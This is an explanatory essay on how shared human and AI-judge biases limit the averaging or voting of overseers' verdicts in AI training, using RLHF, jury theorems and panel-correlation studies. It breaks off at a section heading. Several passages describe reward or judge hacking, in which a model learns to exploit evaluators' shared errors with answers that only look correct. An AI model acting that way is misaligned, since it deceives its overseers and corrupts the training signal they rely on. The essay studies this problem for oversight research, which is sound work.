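# Correlated human biases in AI oversight: what combining overseers can fix and what needs help from models

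## Human judgement as a training signal, and three kinds of error in it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them partly on human opinion. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns to continue text, which isn't enough to make it a good assistant. So developers show people several answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Many of the mistakes people make in these judgements differ from person to person and fade once a developer collects enough opinions, but some are common to almost everyone, and collecting more opinions doesn't reduce those. Training can then teach a model to exploit the common mistakes by writing answers that merely look right. Research on AI oversight, the checking and correcting of AI systems, therefore has to work out how much combining many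 judgements can fix, and what help has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the models themselves.

### From a verdict to a behaviour

The usual way to train a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model to score well with the reward model. A reward model is a second program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer.

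OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors contributed example answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for another set of about 33,000. A reward model learned to predict the rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm pushed the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But no person looked at the answers that earned reward in the last stage, so their scores depended on what the reward model had learned from the contractors' judgement, good or bad.

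How the absorbing works is easy to see in the mathematics. Developers commonly treat preferences as pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

and training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Quality appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers three times out of four. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 in favour of length, and it comes out the same whether 40 people did the choosing or 40,000.

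Ouyang and colleagues said their model had captured "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. They also tested the finished model on labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred it about as often as the original ones did. So the model had not simply learned the original labellers' quirks. The test is weaker evidence of the model's quality, because a mistaken preference that everyone shares would carry over to new labellers just as well as a sound one.

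In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as now one stage of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for domains where answers can be checked automatically. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists. AI safety research has many such tasks, and on the hardest of them "human approval does not indicate correctness", according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body).

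### Models as judges, and scalable oversight

Good preference data is expensive and slow to collect, so developers often have another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, give the verdict. In an early example described in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI built classifiers out of GPT-4 itself, had them check whether outputs broke a set of human-written rules, and used the results as reward. The practice has since grown enough that Lambert separately covers LLM judges, AI feedback in general, and rubrics (lists of criteria for a particular prompt). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an economic shift towards AI feedback is one more reason to doubt that human feedback can remain a reliable corrective.

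An LLM judge does not get tired, but it may well have learned human errors, because it learned from human writing and usually from human preferences. What follows mostly uses "evaluator" or "judge" to mean any person or model whose verdicts on an AI output serve as a training signal.

Another difficulty arises when the model being trained knows more than its evaluator. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot judge it efficiently. (Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight", which Google DeepMind's *Human AI complementarity* uses.) The general strategy is to turn hard judgements into easier ones that people can make reliably, for instance by giving the evaluator an AI assistant, or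 by having two models argue opposite sides in front of the evaluator, which is called debate.

### Noise, individual bias and shared bias

An AI assistant writes two explanations of why a program crashes, and five reviewers at a software company rate each one out of ten. The short explanation is correct. The long one fills a page and sounds thorough, but it identifies the wrong line of code as the cause.

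Noise is error that varies at random when the same evaluator judges the same thing again. For example, one reviewer gives the short explanation a 6 in the afternoon and, having forgotten it, a 7 the next morning. An individual bias is a stable error that other evaluators do not share. Another reviewer dislikes bullet points and always takes a point off answers that contain them, though none of the others mind. A shared bias is an error that evaluators have in common. All five reviewers trust the longer explanation more and give it about two points too many.

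When the company averages the ratings, the noise shrinks as ratings accumulate. The penalty for bullet points lowers an answer's average score by a fifth of a point in a panel of five, and by a fiftieth in a panel of fifty. The average still includes the full two points for length, however many such reviewers the company hires.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony draw the lines a little differently. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the errors. If family members guess how long a new kitchen will take, they all guess too low (bias) and their guesses differ (noise). On that definition, the reviewer who dislikes bullet points is a source of noise, because the panel's judgements vary with who sits on it. Separating that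 reviewer's habit from day-to-day variation is still useful here because the remedies differ. Asking the same person twice reduces the day-to-day variation but not the habit, which only other people's ratings can dilute.

Kahneman and Sibony also report that when an investment firm had its analysts value the same company from the same figures, any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average. With differences that large, averaging could help a good deal. But this kind of exercise measures only how far people differ, so it would not have revealed an error that all the analysts shared.

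Shared bias matters so much in training because a reward model can learn it. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots all land off target in the same area, so anyone who has seen five of them would predict that a sixth will land there too. A reward model is trained to make similar predictions about human judgements. It cannot predict random error, but it can learn a consistent preference for longer answers as readily as a preference for correct ones.

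Experiments in ordinary machine learning support this. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compared artificial errors in training labels with errors made by human annotators. The artificial errors stood out because a trained model assigned them low probability. The human errors were harder to tell apart from correct labels. They were correlated with the text of the item, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task. Unlike random noise, such errors do not average out over many examples. This qualifies the common reassurance, which appears in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), that averaging may leave flawed preference pairs usable for training.

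Length is only one candidate for a shared bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that people believe confident statements more readily than hesitant ones, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point to decades of psychology research on systematic distortions: adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, and a number they have just seen can shift their estimates towards it. Researchers have rarely applied that work to how people judge open-ended text.

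### Many judges for one question, or one question in many parts

Distributed oversight, which combines several verdicts into one, takes two quite different forms. In the first, a developer puts the same question to many people and pools their answers, as the software company did. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for experiments on the human side of AI safety, points out that majority voting, the simplest version of this, can strengthen weakly good judgements but can also make weakly bad ones worse.

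The alternative is to divide the question among reviewers. One checks whether the line identified as the cause of the crash ever runs, another whether the variable is really empty at that point, and a third whether the proposed fix stops the crash. A rule then combines their answers. A bias towards long explanations has little effect here, since nobody rates the whole explanation. But if all three reviewers have the same false belief about how the programming language handles empty values, that error enters the result three times, and whoever combines the answers may count it as three independent confirmations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises this problem for scalable oversight in general, where methods that break tasks into easier parts may fail because they have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

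### When disagreement is not error

A judgement can be in error only if there is a standard to compare it with. The crash has a cause, so an explanation of it can be wrong. But if the company asks whether its assistant should break bad news bluntly or gently, three reviewers may say bluntly and two gently without anyone being mistaken. Sibony's definition of noise as *unwanted* variability includes the same condition. Variability is unwanted when two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, because they cannot both be right, but in other matters it is harmless or even welcome.

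Differences between people's verdicts can be informative even when a question has a fixed answer. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) had people judge which reply suited a speaker's tone of voice. Each item was built to have a correct answer, but individual accuracy on one of the two tasks ranged from 54 to 100 percent, perhaps because listeners differ in language background and sensitivity to intonation. The researchers reported each person's accuracy separately for that reason. Agreement is no safer a guide than disagreement, as the five reviewers who agreed about the long explanation show.

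For value questions, Irving and Askell suggest a rough standard, which is the answer people would give if they were shown their biases, given all relevant knowledge and allowed to think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It is doubtful that this standard always gives a definite answer. Irving and Askell cite the objection that people don't have a separate rational self beneath their errors, so removing the errors need not leave a settled view. They also expect people and cultures to still disagree after such reflection. An AI system that recognises such a disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

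We can sometimes detect a bias without knowing the right answer, as long as we know what should not affect it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out around 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names, some typical of white and some of African American applicants, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that we can tell the name should not have mattered without knowing which applicant deserved the job. Similarly, if adding a page of padding to an explanation raises its score, the reviewers are biased towards length, whatever the right score was.

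### How research bodies pose the problem

The UK AISI agenda treats systematic human error as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules that lead imperfect participants to a good outcome. It assumes that the quality of outputs is knowable in principle, if not immediately, and that the model in training knows more about the task than its raters or any AI assistants they have. It then lists methods to try: weighting verdicts by the rater's confidence, pooling them, letting raters talk before they decide, giving them more time, letting them question the model, providing weaker AI helpers, or having one copy of the model look for flaws in another's argument. Whether these methods work is an open question, and they don't all address the same kind of error. Pooling and weighting only combine what the raters already believe. If all five reviewers are confident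 about the long explanation, only a method that gives them new information could change the result.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention and capacity for work are limited, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify what lies beyond their expertise. The paper separates bias from contested values, which seems right for the reasons above. The other three bottlenecks look like shortages, but these can also produce shared bias, because raters who all lack the same expertise will tend to miss the same flaw.

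*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, separates three difficulties in overseeing advanced systems: the signal may be noisy, it may contain systematic errors, and it may cost too much. It calls systematic errors the most challenging case when the model is clever enough to exploit them, and compares that model to a student whose teacher is less intelligent. The student may learn to write what earns a high grade while knowing that it is flawed.

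R is the reward the evaluators give, and R* is the reward a perfect evaluator would give. The difference between them becomes dangerous once the model can predict R − R*, because training on R then rewards the model for exploiting the evaluators' errors. This is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's. Anthropic asks for techniques that use the model itself to build a signal, R′, that is closer to R* than R is. This may be possible because a model that can predict where its evaluators go wrong has, in some form, the information they would need to correct themselves.

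A training protocol could address a shared bias in three ways. The first is to *expose* the bias by giving reviewers information that leads them to correct their own verdicts. For example, they might learn that the line blamed in the long explanation never runs, or that they have been rewarding length all week. This depends on whether the reviewers are willing to listen. Irving and Askell thought that a biased judge who adjusts once the bias is revealed could still produce unbiased debates, while one who enjoys having the bias confirmed could make debates worse.

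It could *repair the signal* by taking two points off long answers after the reviewers have scored them. This would work even if the reviewers refused to change how they score, but someone has to know that the bias exists, its direction and roughly how large it is.

Or it could *tolerate* the error, reaching the right outcome even though some answers stay wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, explains what that would require. Repeating a question is enough to overcome noise, but a procedure facing a systematic error has to find different questions to ask, possibly without knowing which answers are wrong.

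## The mathematics of combining several overseers

Suppose the long explanation at the software company, the one that blames the wrong line of code, deserves 4 out of ten. We can write any reviewer's score for it as a sum:

score = truth + b + a + e

The shared bias b is the same for every reviewer, in this example two points for length. The individual bias a differs between reviewers but stays the same when a reviewer scores the explanation again, while the noise e changes with each scoring. The individual bias averages zero across reviewers because any nonzero average is counted in b, and the noise averages zero over repeated scorings.

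When the company averages n scores, the truth and b come through whole, because every score contains them. The error of the average is therefore b plus the average of n values of a + e. To see how large this extra part typically is, square it. The square contains n squared errors, one per reviewer, and n(n − 1) products of two different reviewers' errors, all divided by n². If the reviewers' errors have nothing to do with one another, the products average zero, which leaves n variances divided by n². (A variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean.) Writing V(a) and V(e) for the variances of the individual biases and the noise, we get

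expected squared error = b² + (V(a) + V(e)) / n.

With b = 2 and both variances equal to 1, a single reviewer has an expected squared error of 6. Five reviewers reduce it to 4.4 and fifty to 4.04, almost all of which comes from the bias towards length. Asking one reviewer fifty times is worse, because only the noise shrinks and the error cannot fall below 5.

### Why agreement is no evidence

Subtracting one reviewer's score from another's cancels both the truth and the shared bias b, leaving only the differences in individual bias and noise. The spread of the scores, or the rate at which reviewers agree to within a point, would therefore be the same whether the shared bias were zero or five points. This is why the exercise at Kahneman and Sibony's investment firm could not have revealed a shared error, however many valuations it compared. Comparing scores for an explanation with and without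 padding can reveal one, because b differs between the two versions.

When reviewers agree across many items, a shared bias can look like reliability. Reviewers who all reward length will tend to score the same answers high and the same answers low. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much of this agreement comes from quality and how much from length.

A well-known identity might seem to offer a way out through variety. In what the social scientist Scott Page calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem,

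error of the average = average individual error − diversity,

where errors are squared distances from the truth and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own mean. It follows from expanding the squares, so it holds for any set of numbers whatever. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains, a weaker consequence also survives many other ways of measuring error: in expectation, the average answer does better than an answer picked at random.

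A more diverse panel is not necessarily a better one, though the identity can seem to imply that it is. In each of the three examples below, a panel of five reviewers scores the long explanation, whose correct score is 4.

| Scores | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

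The panel with scores from 2 to 10 has more than three times the diversity of the panel above it, but its average is just as wrong because the added variety raised the average individual error by the same amount. In the bottom row, every reviewer is one point less impressed by length. Diversity is back at 2, and the error of the average has dropped by three quarters because the shared bias is smaller. That bias counts entirely toward the average individual error. Diversity does help when the company recruits people who are biased the other way or not at all, but to find them the company has to know which way the existing panel leans, and it can't learn that from the spread of the scores.

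### Correlated errors and the effective number of judges

The division by n relied on the products of different reviewers' errors averaging zero. Over a large set of items this is unlikely for people who trained in the same field and read the same answers. Let V now be the variance of one evaluator's error across items, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two evaluators. Each product then averages rV, and the same sum as before gives

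variance of the average error = (nV + n(n − 1)rV) / n² = V(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, this falls towards a limit of rV, so r is the fraction of the error variance that the evaluators share.

This correlation mostly reflects the shared bias across many items. Overseers who share a liking for length all overrate long answers but not short ones, so their errors are correlated. A bias of the same size on every item doesn't affect r, and Page's version of the formula adds its square as a separate term. Such a constant bias does little harm in training on comparisons, though, because it raises both answers' scores equally.

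We can now ask how many independent judges would do as well as the correlated panel. A panel of m independent judges has an average error with variance V/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred count as less than 3.3, and no panel can exceed 1/r, or about 3.3. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Clemen and Winkler studied a decision maker who consults experts with jointly distributed errors, and found that the upper bounds on what such experts can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

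The effective number can mislead because it measures a panel against its own members. Suppose the shared part of the error has variance 1. If each judge adds private noise of variance 1, then r is 0.5 and the panel can never count as more than two judges. If the private noise has variance 3 instead, r falls to 0.25 and the ceiling rises to four. The ceiling is higher only because the individual judges are worse, and the panel's average still can't get below a squared error of 1.

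How large r is for real panels of people or models is a matter for measurement, but Broomell and Budescu also worked out where it comes from. In their model, experts form an opinion by weighting a set of cues, and each expert adds some random error. The correlation between two experts rises with the similarity of their weights and falls with their unreliability, but the correlation between the cues themselves turns out to be central. Imagine one reviewer who looks only at how long an answer is and another who looks only at how confident it sounds. They have no criterion in common. If long answers usually sound confident, their scores will correlate as strongly as length and confidence do, apart from noise. A company that hires reviewers with different habits may therefore get less independence than it paid for. (Broomell and Budescu assume unbiased judges, so their model explains why experts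 agree and leaves open whether they are right.)

The decision researcher Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that when adding someone to a panel, it can be better to choose the person who most lowers the average correlation between members than the person with the best individual record.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Developers often ask overseers to choose between two answers instead of scoring them, and then take a majority vote instead of an average. The classic result on majority votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, lists four conditions for the theorem: the jury chooses between two alternatives by simple majority, each juror has a better than even chance of being right, this chance is the same for all jurors, and they vote independently. If all four hold, a jury with an odd number of members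 is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If every juror is right with probability 0.62, the share of correct votes in a very large jury will be close to 62 percent, which is a majority. The majority's accuracy rises quickly with jury size, to about 80 percent with eleven such jurors and about 99 percent with 101. The same law makes large juries worse when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.38, a large jury is almost certain to be wrong, and accuracy is highest with a single juror.

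Suppose the software company now shows its reviewers pairs of explanations, one correct and one wrong, and asks which is correct. On 80 percent of the pairs, each reviewer is right with probability 0.7. The other 20 percent are traps, in which the wrong explanation is longer and looks more thorough, and each reviewer is right with probability 0.3. The reviewers don't confer, and their votes are independent given the kind of pair.

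| | Ordinary pairs | Traps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Majority of eleven | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| Unlimited panel | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The panel of eleven is clearly more accurate overall than a single reviewer. It does much better on ordinary pairs but worse on the traps, which a single reviewer gets right three times in ten. An unlimited panel gets every ordinary pair right and every trap wrong. Eleven truly independent reviewers, each with the same individual accuracy of 62 percent, would already do as well as this unlimited panel, and larger groups of them would do better still.

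### What dependence does to the theorem

These reviewers are dependent even though they never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes inferring independence from a lack of communication as a tempting mistake. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but votes are still correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language and methodology, or a hot room. If one reviewer gets a pair wrong, the pair is more likely to be a trap, so the next reviewer is more likely to get it wrong too. In the example, the correlation between two reviewers' being right is about 0.11.

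We can restore independence by looking at ordinary pairs and traps separately, as we did above, but then the other premise fails, because the reviewers are less accurate than a coin flip on the traps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. People may well be right more often than not over a broad class of questions, but the more finely we sort the questions by what the voters have in common, the more likely we are to find a class on which most of them are wrong.

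A version of the theorem for such cases assumes that votes are independent given the circumstances and that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, and the same must hold at every distance from one half. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones under these assumptions, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. For the company's reviewers, this limit is the 80 percent in the table.

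The original conclusion can survive some dependence between voters. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved that the theorem still holds if the average correlation between voters stays under a certain bound. According to Kaniovski, the bound tightens as the jury grows, so a correlation that is harmless in a small panel may be too high for a large one. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) generalises the theorem's result for very large groups. It shows that a suitable voting rule will find the right answer as long as the average covariance between voters (correlation before rescaling) shrinks towards zero as the population grows. That is plausible for a population in which each person picks up opinions from a few acquaintances, since most pairs of people then have little to do with each other. It is much less plausible for a panel in which everyone reads the same persuasive answer.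 In the trap example, the covariance between every two reviewers is 0.0256 no matter how many are hired.

These bounds guarantee success when a panel meets them, but a panel that breaks them may still succeed. Kaniovski stresses that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how a majority will perform. For example, reviewers who are right with probability 0.78 on half the pairs and 0.46 on the other half have an individual accuracy of 62 percent and a correlation of 0.11, as before, but an unlimited panel of them would be right only half the time. If they are instead right with probability 0.54 on four fifths of the pairs and 0.94 on the rest, both figures are the same, but an unlimited panel would never be wrong. A measured correlation therefore helps predict how the error of an average score will shrink, but predicting majority votes also requires knowing how often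 most of the evaluators are wrong together. Kaniovski also finds conditions under which enlarging a positively correlated jury makes it worse up to a certain size and better after that.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) is the closest match to the trap example. In the paper's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no evidence. In the model, votes depend on the truth only through the shared evidence, and they are independent only given that evidence. Majority voting removes the jurors' random mistakes in interpreting the evidence but cannot correct for misleading evidence. As jurors are added, the probability of a correct verdict converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For the company's reviewers, that probability is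 0.8, and each reviewer votes the way the evidence points with probability 0.7.

Dietrich and List's misleading evidence would fool even an ideal observer, so nobody could do better without new facts. But the long explanation might contain an error that a careful reader could find from the text and the code. The arithmetic of voting is the same in both cases, but the 80 percent ceiling comes from these reviewers' habits, so a reviewer who read differently could exceed it.

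Dietrich and List also ask how confident a verdict should make us. Suppose all eleven reviewers choose the same explanation. If they were independent jurors with an accuracy of 62 percent, the chance that they were right would be over 99 percent. With the traps it is 80 percent. Unanimity almost certainly means that something about the pair inclined all the reviewers toward the same explanation, but that explanation may be wrong. A vote of six to five is right 62 percent of the time. If a developer discarded close votes and kept the unanimous ones as reliable training data, one in five of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

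### When an optimiser chooses the items

So far the mix of pairs has been fixed, as in a benchmark or a court's caseload. In training, the mix changes, because the model writes the answers and the reviewers' verdicts determine which kinds it writes more of.

Out of every hundred pairs, a single reviewer rewards the wrong explanation in 38. Of these, 14 are traps, and the other 24 are random slips on ordinary pairs, which have nothing in common for a model to learn. The panel of eleven rewards the wrong explanation in only about 25 pairs, but about 18 of these are traps. The panel therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a much larger share of them reward the same trick. A single reviewer chooses the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when it is written as a trap and 30 percent of the time when it is not, while the panel does so 92 percent and 8 percent of the time. Using the panel more than doubles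 the advantage of a misleading answer over a plainly wrong one, from 40 percentage points to 84.

Anthropic uses R − R* for the gap between the reward given and the reward a perfect evaluator would give. Averaging overseers' rewards removes the part of this gap that no model could have predicted. It leaves the part a model can exploit, with less noise around it.

Suppose training raises the share of traps from 20 to 60 percent, while the reviewers judge as before. The single reviewer is now right on 46 percent of pairs, the panel of eleven on about 42 percent, and an unlimited panel on 40 percent. Even a unanimous verdict of eleven is more likely to be wrong than right. Larger panels now do worse than smaller ones, reversing the earlier order. In this example, the reversal happens once traps make up more than half the pairs, which is also when the condition that favourable circumstances be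 at least as common as unfavourable ones stops holding.

So averaging helps on a fixed set of questions but can hurt when an optimiser chooses them. A developer who compared the two arrangements on a test set before training would have found the panel 75 percent accurate and the alternative 62 percent, and would reasonably have chosen the panel. But the test would have measured accuracy on answers that the model would stop writing during training.

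How far this happens in practice depends on the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The example is unfair to panels because it leaves out reviewers' individual biases. A model trained against one reviewer could also learn that this reviewer dislikes bullet points, and would then have more errors to exploit than it would against a panel, which dilutes such quirks. Whether the lone reviewer does better than the panel depends on how many of a person's exploitable errors are personal and how many are common to everyone. The share of traps also might not reach 60 percent if misleading answers are hard to write or correct ones are easy to find.

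In the example, raising each reviewer's accuracy on traps from 30 to 55 percent would raise the accuracy of a majority of eleven from 8 to 63 percent on them, and adding reviewers would raise it further. As long as each reviewer's accuracy on traps stays below 50 percent, adding votes makes the verdicts on them worse. A panel that collects only votes therefore can't benefit from its size on those pairs until its members judge them correctly more than half the time.

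## Measured error correlation in panels of people and of AI judges

To measure how often the members of a panel are wrong about the same items, a researcher needs many judgements on many items and an answer key. If the people who wrote the key share a mistake with the panel, the mistake counts as a correct answer.

### Bias and noise among forecasters

Forecasting avoids the problem with the answer key, because the outcomes eventually become known. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used these forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise* to estimate how much of people's error came from each of three sources: bias, missing information and noise.

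They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no information, the best answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will answer 0 or 0.5, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will answer too high on average, which is bias. A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also answer 0 or 0.5, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

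Satopää and colleagues scored each forecast in the tournament by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They estimated that removing all the noise would cut the error by roughly half, and that removing the bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. The bias was mostly a tendency to overestimate how often the status quo would change.

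Even a large crowd would not necessarily remove half the error, because noise in this model can include errors that forecasters share as well as individual biases, which a crowd dilutes. If everyone in the coin game heard about the same unrelated toss, all the answers would shift together, and the crowd's average in any one round would be no better than a single answer. The shift would still count as noise in this model because it cancels out over many rounds. Satopää and colleagues allow for forecasts of the same event to be correlated, and note that the cause may be shared information or shared misconceptions.

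The tournament also tested ways of improving forecasters. A course in probabilistic reasoning warned people about biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Among people working alone, it lowered noise from 0.91 to 0.70 on the model's scale, but bias only from 0.46 to 0.45. Part of this difference may arise because the model counts overconfidence as noise. Working in teams was the only intervention that clearly reduced bias. Trained forecasters had a bias of 0.31 in teams, compared with 0.42 when working alone. The organisers had told the teams to question one another's reasoning and beware of groupthink, so members received arguments as well as numbers.

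In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) later applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

### When people see one another's estimates

When people see each other's answers but no arguments, their answers can become more alike without the group becoming more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending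 on the question.

The crowd had a shared bias before anyone saw other people's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues summarised the first estimates by their geometric mean, which suits guesses that differ by orders of magnitude. This mean was too low on all six questions, by between 12 and 55 percent. For example, the border is 734 kilometres long, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 338.

When students saw other people's estimates, the diversity of their groups fell sharply, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The true value therefore ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it. The students also became more confident, which Lorenz and colleagues treat as misplaced. That seems only partly right. By Page's identity, if diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount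 as diversity. A typical student did end up closer to the truth. But outsiders consulting the group would be worse off, because they would now see close agreement around a wrong number.

In one condition the collective error did fall slightly, but largely by accident. The students saw the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had pulled upwards. Most students had guessed too low, so moving towards this inflated mean brought them closer to the truth.

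Other researchers have questioned how general the result is. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) calls it surprising, because earlier experiments had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulated crowd to argue that influence can help or harm, depending on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. A developer can avoid the issue by hiding ratings until all reviewers have submitted theirs.

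### Nine AI judges that count as two

AI judges normally vote without seeing each other's votes, and developers often choose them from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven model families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. (All are older than the best models of late 2026.)

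The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. People may reasonably differ, for example, on whether "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A man is performing for an audience". Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and counted the majority label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, as in preference training.

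On MNLI, the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of judges then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Kohli also simulated how well the majority would have done if the nine judges had voted independently given the correct label and how much people disagreed about the item.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
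|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it everywhere else, although a developer would need the answer key to know which member was best. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. The nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected under independence.

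Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9. Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

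Adding more judges would not help much. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Removing a judge improved accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases.

Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes more cleverly. One method estimates each judge's habits from how the judges agree, without using the answer key, and another weights judges by their past accuracy. At best, these two methods closed 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which chooses weights that offset correlated errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI, so Kohli regards it as unstable.

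Hard items could produce correlated errors without any shared bias. Kohli's simulation adjusts for this by sorting items by how much people disagreed on them, which explained only 7 percent of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5 percent with a finer sorting. The adjustment would miss any items that are easy for people but hard for language models. This hardly matters for oversight, because an item that people find easy and AI judges reliably get wrong is a trap in the sense of the earlier example, whatever makes it hard for the judges.

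### Are people more independent?

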